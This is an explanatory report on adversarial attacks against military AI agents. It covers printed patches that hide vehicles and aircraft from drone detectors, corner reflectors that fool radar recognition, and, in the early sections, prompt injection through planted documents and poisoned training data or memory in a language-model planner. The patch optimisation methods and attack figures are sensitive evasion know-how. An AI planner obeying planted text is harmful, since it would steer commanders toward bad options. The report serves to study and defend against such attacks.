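# Adversarial attacks on military AI agents: sensing, planning and communication

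## What military AI agents are and how they can be attacked

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system go wrong by controlling something it takes in, such as the scene in front of a camera, a radio signal, a document, a message from another machine, or the data it learned from. Computer scientists have studied such attacks on image-recognition software for more than a decade. They have become a military concern because armed forces are adopting AI agents, which interpret sensor data, plan a response and exchange messages with people and other agents. An enemy has reason to interfere with each of these steps.

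### What makes a system an agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by observing its surroundings, choosing actions and carrying them out with limited human direction. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree and look for four traits, which they take from a 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. An agent is autonomous, so it runs without a person directing each step. It reacts to changes around it, including unforeseen ones. It takes initiative by choosing how to meet an objective that an operator sets. It communicates with people and other systems, and can delegate parts of a task. A thermostat runs unattended and reacts to the temperature, but it lacks initiative because it cannot choose how to meet an objective.

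*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more narrowly, as a system that is built on a large language model, keeps track of events over several turns, plans, and changes its environment through software tools or messages to other agents. This definition suits office software but excludes a drone that steers by a rule learned in simulation. An enemy can mislead such a drone just as well, so the broader definition fits the military case better.

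Much of the military interest in AI agents is in command and control (C2), the work by which commanders understand a situation, decide what to do and direct forces. Militaries want agents for this work because they are fast. John Boyd, an American air force officer, described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side gains the advantage. Software shortens the loop by reading every incoming report at once.

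### Systems in service and on trial

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project. It builds on work by the contractors Palantir, whose software underpins the Pentagon's existing Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, which supplies technology for coordinating agents. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a separate programme, SABER, for attacking the US military's own AI-enabled battlefield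 systems to find their weaknesses.

Agent Network is only the most visible case. A defence intelligence security official not directly involved in the project told Defense One that many defence offices were starting to deploy agents and that staff could build their own (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The official thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If that is right, nobody will have a complete list of the places where an enemy's text or data could enter.

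Physical machines are at an earlier stage. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a demonstration on 15 October 2026 in which four robotic vehicles hunted for targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The vehicles came from RACER, a DARPA programme for driverless off-road driving. Guided by satellite imagery, one vehicle started up a hill while the others waited, and stopped halfway when it detected a possible target. Two more moved forward in support, and a simulated rocket strike followed on a target about 300 yards away. An operator could review what the vehicles had found and choose whether to launch an explosive drone. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also reported that a human had to approve any engagement.

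The British Army has tried something similar in Kenya. During an exercise named Haraka Storm, a tracked robot called Gereon fed targets into ASGARD, the army's digital targeting network, as West (2026) reported in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*. ARX Robotics, the robot's maker, claims that this made the path from detection to strike ten times faster. Szondy (2026), in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, adds that two of the robots served as forward scouts, connected to both HX-2 attack drones and the network.

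Britain's larger plan is a Digital Targeting Web that will connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", according to *Building the Digital Targeting Web* from Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, says the first elements are due in 2026. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper by Noah Sylvia for the think tank RUSI, still discusses how to turn the concept into a lasting capability across the forces. Ukraine is further along. Its digital ministry, quoted by POST, says the DELTA combat network supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. Agents plug into networks like these, and a false report that enters one can spread widely.

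### Five drones and a planner

Armies are also practising with groups of drones. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports a live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes. A much simpler, invented example shows how information moves through such a group.

Five scout drones are looking for one enemy vehicle in hilly country. Each carries a camera and a satellite-navigation receiver. The camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers. An object detector, a model that finds and labels objects in an image and gives each a confidence score, marks part of the grid as "vehicle, 0.91". The drone combines this mark with its own position and heading to estimate where the vehicle is on the map. This estimate, updated with every new image, is the drone's internal picture. The drones share their estimates and merge them into a single position. Each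 drone then chooses where to fly next using a policy, a rule learned by trial and error for picking an action based on what it observes.

The merged position goes by radio to a planner at headquarters. The planner is a language model surrounded by software of the kind Richard and colleagues describe. This software includes a control loop that calls the model and splits up the task, a memory that lasts from one shift to the next, and tools for querying databases and sensors. The planner reads the drones' report together with intelligence documents, weather data and messages from other units, and writes out options, such as continuing to watch, sending a patrol or striking. A human commander picks one. When the drones move in response to the order, their cameras record a different scene.

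Only the cameras observe the vehicle directly. Every later step, including the commander's decision, relies on the output of an earlier one. Requiring a human to approve each strike prevents the planner from firing by itself, but the commander bases that approval on a position and a label. If both are false, approval given in good faith provides no protection. The commander could ask for the raw video or send a patrol to look, but these checks take up time that the system was bought to save.

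An enemy can reach the example at five places.

| What the enemy touches | Way into the five-drone system | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A printed pattern or a written sign within view of the cameras | The detector misses the vehicle or gives it the wrong label |
| Signal | False satellite-navigation signals | The drones compute wrong positions for themselves and so for the vehicle |
| Message | False estimates from a captured drone, or from a transmitter that imitates one | The merged position moves away from the true one |
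| Document | Text planted in material that the planner reads | The options omit a good course or favour a bad one |
| Training data | Altered images or records in the collection used to build a model | The fault is present before the drones take off |

The access an attacker needs varies widely. Anyone who owns a vehicle can change what an agent's sensors record by painting it. To send a message that the other drones accept, an attacker must capture a radio or break the encryption. Tampering with training data requires access to a supplier, perhaps months or years before the fighting, and some luck about which data the supplier ends up using.

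Chu points out that an attacker can install something in an agent weeks before it has any effect, and that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each permitted. In the example, a planted document might enter the planner's memory on Monday and influence an option on Friday, and a guard program would have no forbidden action to catch on either day.

### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

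Shaza Arif (2025), writing for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, sorts attacks on machine learning into three classes. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to a model in use so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In poisoning, the attacker inserts bad data during training so that the model learns a wrong pattern. One form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to copy it or to recover sensitive information. Extraction does not mislead anyone by itself, but a military attacker could use the copy to practise other attacks.

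Not all attacks on agents fit neatly into categories such as evasion. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. This is closest to evasion because it happens during use and does not change the model. A false position report from a captured drone may involve no machine learning, since one false number can distort a plain average of five.

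Arif lists hypothetical military examples of these classes, including radar evasion, poisoned sonar models that confuse friendly ships with hostile ones, and misdirected strikes on land.

Four older problems resemble adversarial attacks but need different remedies. Ordinary noise, such as rain on the lens or a dusty road, is not deliberate and does not target the model's weak points. Jamming drowns out a signal, and the victim usually notices because the picture or the radio link disappears. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one. It belongs to electronic warfare, but it can also deliver an adversarial input when the attacker shapes the false signal to cause a particular mistake in a model. Network intrusion means breaking into computers, and an intruder could simply delete a vehicle from the map. Evasion needs no break-in. The model gives a wrong answer even though the camera works,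 the software runs as written, and no log shows an unauthorised user.

### How a small change produces a wrong answer

The standard way to write down an evasion attack is as an optimisation problem. Let x be the input (for an image, the list of its pixel values), y the correct answer and f the model. The loss L is a number that measures how badly the model's answer fits the correct one. The attacker looks for a change δ, to add to x, that solves

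maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Size is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.05 lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel's value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "ambulance" rather than just "not a tank", minimises the loss for that answer instead.

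For example, a model might classify a two-pixel image x = (x₁, x₂) by computing the score s = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ and answering "vehicle" whenever s is above zero. For x = (0.5, 0.6), the score is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the model correctly answers "vehicle". With ε = 0.05, the attacker lowers the pixel with a positive weight and raises the pixel with a negative weight, so the change is δ = (−0.05, +0.05). The new image is (0.45, 0.65), its score is 0.9 − 0.975 = −0.075, and the answer becomes "no vehicle". The loss ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), a common loss for this kind of model, rises from 0.64 to 0.73.

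Of the four ways to move both pixels by 0.05, only lowering the first and raising the second changes the answer. Lowering both gives a score of 0.075, raising both gives 0.125, and raising the first while lowering the second gives 0.275.

The larger the image, the more an attack can move a detector's score compared with random noise. Suppose the score is a weighted sum over n pixels whose weights all have the same magnitude w. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by nεw. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move it by about √n × εw. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, n is 10,000, so the attack moves the score a hundred times as far as the noise. A detector's good record in rain and dust is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against an opponent.

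For small changes to its input, a real detector behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process. For a printed pattern, the attacker may change the pixels as much as the printer allows, but only inside the printed area. Text has no natural equivalent of a faint change, so researchers either limit the number of words or set no limit and check only whether the passage would look out of place.

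### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient requires the model's internal weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these weights and knows how the system works. A black-box attacker has no such knowledge and can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the real one. Researchers call this transfer. Attackers can also have varying degrees of partial knowledge. For example, an enemy might know which public model a contractor started from but nothing about the contractor's later training.

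Some of these attacks are harder in war than in a laboratory. The owner of the vehicle cannot read the confidence scores on board a hostile drone, and at best sees whether the drone turns towards the vehicle or flies on. Attacks that need thousands of queries therefore look unpromising against the five drones, and a substitute model looks more practical. But drones crash, and the enemy can recover them with their models on board. A white-box test probably overstates what an enemy can do in the first week of a war, but it is still the prudent test for a system that must keep working after the enemy has learned its secrets.

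An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. An enemy with a perfect copy of the planner can't use it to attack the planner without some way to feed it a document. A partisan with paint can alter the scene but may know nothing about detectors.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker intended. This figure means little without a control. Suppose that testers photograph a vehicle from 100 positions. The detector misses the bare vehicle in 10 photographs, the vehicle with a plain grey board on its roof in 40, and the vehicle with a patterned board of the same size in 70. The patterned board could be reported as 70% successful, but 10 of those misses would have happened anyway, 30 more come from covering part of the roof, and the pattern accounts for the last 30. The distinction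 matters for defence because a filter that recognises adversarial patterns would not prevent the misses that a tarpaulin would also cause.

Tests of attacks on language models also need a fair comparison, because a planner sometimes recommends a poor option with no enemy involved. A fair test compares the planner's recommendation from the document containing the planted passage with its recommendation from the same document when that passage is replaced by harmless text of equal length.

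The number of attempts matters as much as how much control the attacker has. If each attempt works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This helps someone who can plant ten documents and needs only one to work. Hiding a vehicle from video is harder because the attacker has to succeed repeatedly. A pattern that defeats the detector in 90% of single images would escape detection in all of 50 independent images only about one time in 200. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so the true chance is higher, by an amount that depends on how the drone moves and how many detections it needs before it reports a vehicle.

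## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from image detectors

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a vision model err. If a vehicle's owner lays one on the roof or on the ground alongside, the object detector on a drone overhead misses the vehicle or detects it with so little confidence that the software discards the detection. A typical patch is a blotch of bright abstract colour, and a person looking at the photograph would still see the vehicle, with something odd on or beside it.

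A patch therefore helps only where software screens the images first and people review just the ones it flags. Armies are moving towards this arrangement because drones collect far more video than analysts can watch.

### Making a patch

The attacker first needs a detector to develop the pattern against. The attacker changes only the pattern and keeps the detector's weights fixed. Most published tests are white-box attacks on the same detector that the attacker used to develop the pattern.

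The pattern starts as random colour. A program pastes it onto the vehicles in a batch of overhead photographs, runs the detector, adjusts the pattern one small step along the gradient towards a lower score, and repeats with new photographs. Before each pasting, it randomly changes the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast and adds noise, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact size, angle and brightness. Researchers call this method expectation over transformations.

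Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, combined the detector's score with two penalties. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker solves

minimise E[ max s(x ⊕ t(P)) ] + a · NPS(P) + b · TV(P).

P is the pattern, x is a photograph, t is one random combination of changes, and x ⊕ t(P) is the photograph with the changed pattern pasted in. The detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each photograph and gives each an objectness score s, its estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. One box above the threshold is enough to reveal the vehicle, so the attacker lowers the highest score. E is the average over photographs and random changes, which the program estimates from a fresh sample in each round.

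NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth areas over speckle. The weights a and b set how much each penalty counts. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the smoothness weight in simulation. With no smoothness penalty, their pattern cut objectness by 33%. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to about 80%, but a very heavy one lowered it to 47% because the pattern had become nearly uniform in colour.

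Because the formula averages the detector's scores, it can favour a pattern that fails badly from one angle. Suppose a detector reports a vehicle when its score is above 0.5, and the attacker cares about four camera angles. A pattern that scores 0.4 from every angle hides the vehicle from all four. A pattern that scores 0.1 from three angles and 0.9 from the fourth has a lower average (0.3), so the formula ranks it higher, but a drone that circles the vehicle will detect it from the fourth angle. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the brittleness of vehicle camouflage to this problem. Its method searches for the combinations of angle, distance and light in which a pattern does worst, and improves the pattern for those. Compared with the best earlier method, it lowered detectors' average precision by a further 6.56% in simulation and 6.12% in physical tests. Average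 precision combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

A pattern designed to work in many conditions is also much less effective in any one of them. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested patterns against a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an image as vehicle or something else. Patterns fitted to a single photograph removed the vehicle label from 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A pattern designed for every vehicle, height and placement removed it from 6.5%, and a printable version from only 3.0%. The 47.0% figure is an upper limit on what to expect in practice, because an attacker cannot know the enemy's photograph in advance.

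More realistic training images do not always produce a more effective patch. Du and colleagues added simulated rain, fog, snow and autumn leaves to the training photographs, and the resulting roof patch did worse than one trained without weather, even on test images with weather in them. Woo and Lee also found that weather-trained patterns did worse when measured by objectness, but those patterns reduced average precision more in every placement, so whether leaving weather out helps depends on the measure.

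Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than they had assumed in their program. In simulation, restricting the pattern to colours that the printer could produce lowered the attack's success rate on two of four detectors, as expected, but raised it on three of six segmentation models. Tests with eleven further patterns ruled out the vividness and number of the colours as explanations, and the cause remains unknown.

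### Aircraft in overhead images

Patches against overhead detectors go back to TNO, a Dutch research organisation that worked with the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) started from the problem that a camouflage net takes a long time to spread over a large aircraft, and the outline may still show. If the detector misses the aircraft, the image never reaches the analyst, so a small pattern might replace a large net.

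The team tested the YOLOv2 detector on about 850 Google Earth and satellite images of aircraft. They digitally pasted in each pattern and compared it with a square of random noise of the same size, to account for the effect of simply covering part of the aircraft. A patch one fifth as wide and as high as the box around the aircraft cut average precision to 5.6%. Noise cut it to 52.3%, so nearly half of the patch's effect came from covering part of the aircraft. A patch half as wide and as high, covering 1% of the box, better isolated the pattern's effect, with average precision of 37.8% compared with 94.0% for noise.

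Patches that were more convenient for the attacker were much less effective. With the patch beside the aircraft instead of on it, the detector's average precision fell only from 99.0% to 83.3%. A less colourful patch, which people would find harder to spot, was also much weaker, and two very small patches did no better than one small one. However, a single pattern worked on many types of aircraft.

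The team did not print the patch, but they expected a printed version to behave much like the digital one, because the training had included changes of size, angle and contrast, and because printed patterns had already hidden people from detectors at ground level. Later work looked for better placements. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes patterns designed to hide aircraft from overhead detectors in the physical world, and *CBA* (2023) moves the pattern into the background so that it does not have to cover the target.

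### What height does to a pattern

A camera far above the ground cannot record fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues considered a square panel 2 metres wide with 256 pattern cells along each side, photographed so that one pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground. The number of cells that fall within the width of one pixel is

ρ = R × g / s = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2,

where R is the number of cells across the panel, g is the width of ground in one pixel (in metres) and s is the width of the panel. The whole panel spans about 36 pixels, since 2.0 / 0.056 ≈ 36. Each pixel blends a block of roughly seven by seven cells into one colour, so a fine chequerboard of black and white cells would come out as flat grey. For stripes to survive, each pair of one light and one dark stripe must span at least two pixels, which here means 11 cm, or about 14 cells.

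The attacker can allow for this loss of detail by drawing the pattern in coarse blocks from the start, and the training program used by Shrestha and colleagues blurs the pattern to match what the camera records. But the attacker then has far less detail to work with, because the camera records about 1,300 pixels of a panel that has 65,536 cells.

With the camera they simulated, 5.6 cm per pixel corresponds to a height of about 40 metres. At 80 metres the panel would span only 18 pixels. The limit depends on the sensor's resolution as well as height: at 40 metres, a sensor with three times as many pixels across the same view would blend only 2.4 cells per pixel. Some detection software loses this extra detail because it shrinks the image before analysing it. The detector that Woo and Lee attacked, for example, works on images of 256 by 256 pixels.

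In simulations with the camera pointing almost straight down, the success rate against one segmentation model fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 18% at 30 to 40 metres, 7% at 40 to 50 metres and 4% above that. Success also fell as the camera tilted, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees across all heights. These rates come from only three simulated vehicles, with 55 to 68 views in each height band, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

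### Printed patches on real cars

Du and colleagues in Adelaide ran one of the first outdoor trials. They attacked YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. They filmed three cars, in a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet on the car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long, so that a driver could park inside the pattern.

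Each ratio below is the average objectness score with the patch divided by the score without it. On the side street, the roof patch gave ratios between 0.20 and 0.34. The ground strips were less effective, with ratios of 0.43 for the grey car and 0.75 for the white one. In the car park, the roof patch gave 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 for the three cars. For a car that normally scores 0.9, a ratio of 0.34 means a score of about 0.31, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. A ratio of 0.75 means a score of about 0.67, so the detector still reports the car.

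The outdoor trial did not include a car with a random or plain panel on its roof, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the learned pattern. In the digital test, random patterns of the same size reduced objectness in the same car park by 51% on average, more than the 25% reduction in the weakest outdoor result.

Five years later, Woo and Lee tested the same two designs against the same detector and added a version with strips on only two sides. In the digital test, the pattern around the car reduced objectness the most, by an average of 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for the roof patch. Random colours reduced it by 20.65% and 29.06%. But the roof patch lowered average precision slightly more, from 56.2% to 6.0%, compared with 7.5% with the surrounding pattern.

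The roof patch worked best outdoors. Woo and Lee sensibly attribute this to the patch moving with the car, whereas strips on the ground change the car's surroundings and so depend on the car standing in exactly the right place. However, Woo and Lee credit their outdoor figures to Du and colleagues, and the figures are identical to the 2021 results. The two papers therefore report the same field trial, although Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence that digital results carry over poorly to the real world.

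### A Jeep in the Mojave

The clearest failure comes from a team led by the RAND Corporation. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some of the footage, the Jeep had printed patches on its roof. Other patches lay on the ground along its route. The team ran four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN on the 22 video sequences.

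The patches worked when added to images digitally. On one set of drone images, the larger patch cut the detector's average precision from 71% to 2%, while a random patch of the same size left it at 71%. But in the desert footage, the team found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. To check for a simple mistake, they photographed the printed sheets up close with a phone, and the patches again filled the image with false detections. A pattern pasted digitally into desert images also worked, so the problem arose somewhere between printing the patches and filming them from the drone.

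The most likely cause was the size of the printed patches. Even in digital tests, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its trained size removed its effect entirely, and the printed patches were shrunk far more than that. A patch 160 pixels wide, trained on satellite images with 30 cm pixels, represents a square 48 metres wide, but the team printed it on a sheet 1.2 metres wide.

The Jeep trial is weak evidence about what a careful attacker could do. The software could vary a patch's size, angle and brightness during training, but the team varied only size, and for only one of eight patches. They reported that this brought no improvement. Du and colleagues, by contrast, scaled the digital patch to the size it would have in the scene and trained it on photographs of the same street and car park that they later filmed. The two teams also tried to cause different errors. The desert patches were meant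 to create false detections and draw the detector away from real objects nearby, so even a working patch on the roof would have marked the Jeep's position with a cluster of false alarms.

### Model cars and an upper bound

Shrestha and colleagues tested printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles. Models can stand in for real vehicles because a car one twentieth of full size, photographed from one twentieth of the distance, fills the same number of pixels as a full-size car. The team took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the pattern, from nearly overhead. In 21 pairs, the simulated camera height fell within the range used in their computer tests. The detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in all 21 of those photographs with the pattern.

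The printed pattern failed in all 21 trials, but its true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate were p, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5% when p = 0.133. The team therefore gives 0.133 as an upper bound with 95% confidence. Their simulation had predicted a rate of 0.121, and a pattern with that rate would fail all 21 trials in about one of every 15 such tests. The test detected no transfer from simulation to print, but it cannot rule out the simulated rate.

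Even this bound seems to favor the defender, because it treats the 21 pairs as independent when they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as a single trial raises the bound to about 0.35. The team excluded the session's one success because it came from closer range than the test's limits allowed. Model cars also cannot reproduce the surface of a full-size vehicle, the air between it and the drone, or the drone's motion.

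Their simulated tests of detectors are more informative because each used an ordinary printed design of the same size as a control. The learned pattern succeeded in 3% to 7% of views, and the ordinary design in 1% to 5%. The learned pattern's advantage over the control was no more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector. The much larger effects in their study came from segmentation models, so a high figure for "aerial perception" may be a poor guide to how well a pattern works against the detector in a drone.

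### A whole car in printed film

A small patch is visible from few angles, so some researchers cover the whole vehicle instead. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size Peugeot 307 in printed matte film. The pattern came from earlier work on the detector YOLOv3. The team had to enlarge it from the scale of a model car and stretch it, because it was made for a different car. They collected 394 photographs of the bare and wrapped car, from ground level and from a rooftop about two storeys up, and ran six detectors on them.

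| Detector | Introduced | Missed, bare car | Missed, wrapped car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2015 | 13.60% | 10.40% |
| SSD | 2016 | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| YOLOv5 | 2020 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| RT-DETR | 2023 | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| YOLO11 | 2024 | 4.39% | 7.35% |

In simulation, the same camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 29% to 60% and RT-DETR's from 13% to 63%. Most of that effect disappeared on the wrapped car. Within the YOLO family, newer versions were less affected. But the two oldest detectors missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the bare one, so age alone does not explain the differences. Similarity to YOLOv3, the detector the camouflage was designed for, seems to matter more.

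The comparison is loose because the two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart in different light, and the test included no car in plain film to show the effect of an ordinary wrap. The windows, wheels and lights had to stay uncovered, which gave the detectors something to recognise. In dim evening light, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time, perhaps because the camera did not record the pattern's fine texture.

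In more striking images taken from a drone, different detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. Di and colleagues think that overhead views are especially vulnerable because they show mostly the patterned surface and hide the wheels. That is plausible, but the drone took only 26 images, and the team gives examples instead of a miss rate. A wrong label is also a lesser success than a miss, because the detector still draws a box around the car and an analyst may well investigate such an implausible label.

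Military designers would prefer a pattern that looks like camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes one made of angular patches in a fixed set of colours. The program adjusts only the points that determine the patches' shapes. The work concerns patterned clothing rather than vehicles, but it is relevant here because it tests recent detectors. On synthetic images, average precision fell from 70% with a random arrangement of one night-time colour scheme to 26% with the learned arrangement. Patterns trained on YOLOv10 also lowered the scores of versions 9, 11 and 12. Swapping the colours for another camouflage palette removed most of the effect, so sun and mud could also weaken the pattern by changing its colours. Fraunhofer has not yet tested it on real cloth.

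### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known field case used car tyres rather than a printed pattern. In September 2023 satellite images showed tyres laid over the wings and bodies of Tu-95 bombers at Engels, an air base in south-western Russia. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect against drones, and that the alliance did not know whether they worked. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

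The images show the tyres, but two Western officials inferred their purpose, and neither presented test results. Moore's claim is believable because a plain square of noise nearly halved YOLOv2's average precision in the TNO experiment. But that result came from one old detector working on satellite pictures. A missile that compares its camera view with a stored image of the target works differently, and might be easier or harder to confuse. The tyres are also not an adversarial patch in the strict sense, because nobody is known to have chosen their arrangement by testing it against a model. If they work, they do so by covering familiar shapes, as a tarpaulin would.

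### Why researchers disagree about the threat

Adhikari and colleagues concluded that patches are "a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage activities", and Du and colleagues also called the threat realistic. Hartnett and colleagues thought earlier work may have overstated the threat. They suspected that even far greater resources would not produce a patch that works across a wide range of real conditions.

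The disagreement is partly about how much the attacker knows in advance. In the successful Adelaide trial, the detector, the place and the rough flying heights were all known. An army hiding aircraft at its own base knows the place and can photograph it from its own drones, but it can only guess the enemy's detector and flying height. If the target is a moving vehicle, the army doesn't know the background either. Patches therefore look more promising for parked aircraft than for the vehicle that the five scout drones are hunting. Those drones also view the vehicle from several directions at once, so a roof pattern that defeats the one overhead may not affect the others.

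Hartnett and colleagues point out that covering a stop sign with a plastic sheet defeats a self-driving car as surely as an elaborate sticker does. By this standard, a patch has to work better than a net or tarpaulin of similar cost, but most trials did not compare them. The TNO team answers that a small patch is quick to lay on something as large as an aircraft. This is a fair point, but only if no person looks at the image. A net and a patch could be used together if the net left the patch visible.

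The defender can respond by lowering the detection threshold. A patch that lowers a vehicle's score from 0.9 to 0.3 hides it at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.25, the threshold that Di and colleagues used. A lower threshold causes more false alarms for people to check. The defender can also use software that finds and blanks out suspicious patches, though this has its own drawbacks.

Much of the evidence concerns old detectors. YOLOv2 was already several years old when TNO attacked it, and Faster R-CNN dated from 2015, seven years before the desert trial. Woo and Lee still used YOLOv3 in 2026 because its explicit objectness score makes the attack easy to study. Recent YOLO versions no longer compute that score, so an attacker has to lower the score for the object's class instead. The Fraunhofer results suggest this is possible, at least on a computer. Old detectors may stay in service on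 cheap drones with little computing power, but none of these trials used a detector known to be in military service.

Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing their simulated success rate from zero would take on the order of a hundred pairs of photographs from a fixed camera position. They suggest extending the test to a full-size vehicle outdoors. To settle the argument about nets, such a trial would also need a plain panel of the same size on the same roof.

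## Deceiving radar, lidar, thermal cameras and satellite navigation

A printed pattern works only against a camera that records its colours. To deceive other sensors, an attacker has to change what they measure, such as the way a vehicle reflects microwaves, the arrival time of a light pulse, the heat leaving a surface or a radio signal from a satellite. The strength of the evidence varies widely by sensor. Attacks on radar recognition have been demonstrated almost entirely in simulation, whereas armies routinely interfere with satellite navigation.

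### Radar images

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into one detailed image. It works at night and through cloud and smoke. A vehicle's metal corners reflect the pulses strongly, so it appears as a cluster of bright points beside a dark shadow. People find these images hard to read, so analysts rely on automatic target recognition, software that identifies the type of vehicle.

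Most attack research uses MSTAR, a public collection of radar images that DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory made in the 1990s. It covers ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 troop carrier and a bulldozer, each viewed from all sides. Recognition models do very well on it. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, and all scored above 96%.

The attack bends the image instead of adding noise to it. A program divides the image into nine cells, then shifts the centre of each cell by a small amount chosen using the model's gradient. It moves the middle cell, which contains the vehicle, less than the eight around it. This works partly because the models rely on the ground around the vehicle as well as on the vehicle. When the attacker had full knowledge of each model, the attack changed the answer on 78.6% of the images that the model had previously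 got right, averaged over the eight models. Eight earlier methods averaged between 69.6% and 74.1%.

To alter a finished radar image, an attacker needs access to the enemy's computers. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) describes how to change the image without that access, using either jamming equipment that alters the radar echo or objects that add strong reflections. The usual object is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back the way it came. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) allows added reflections only on the vehicle itself. Some earlier designs placed bright points in the radar shadow, where no object could produce them because no pulse arrives there.

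The most thorough simulation is in *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. *SAIPAS* drops this assumption and searches for the positions and angles of four reflectors, 30 cm along each side, that would cause the most errors over all directions. Each reflector covers a quarter of the circle, so as one goes out of view the next takes over.

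The four reflectors caused a wrong label in 69.1% of images. Four reflectors placed at random, but with the same all-round coverage, did so in only 7.4%, so most of the effect came from the calculated arrangement. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. When the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, a single reflector reached 99.2%, but the team tested it on the same image they had used to place it. When the attacker's estimate could be wrong by up to 45 degrees, the rate was 47.3%.

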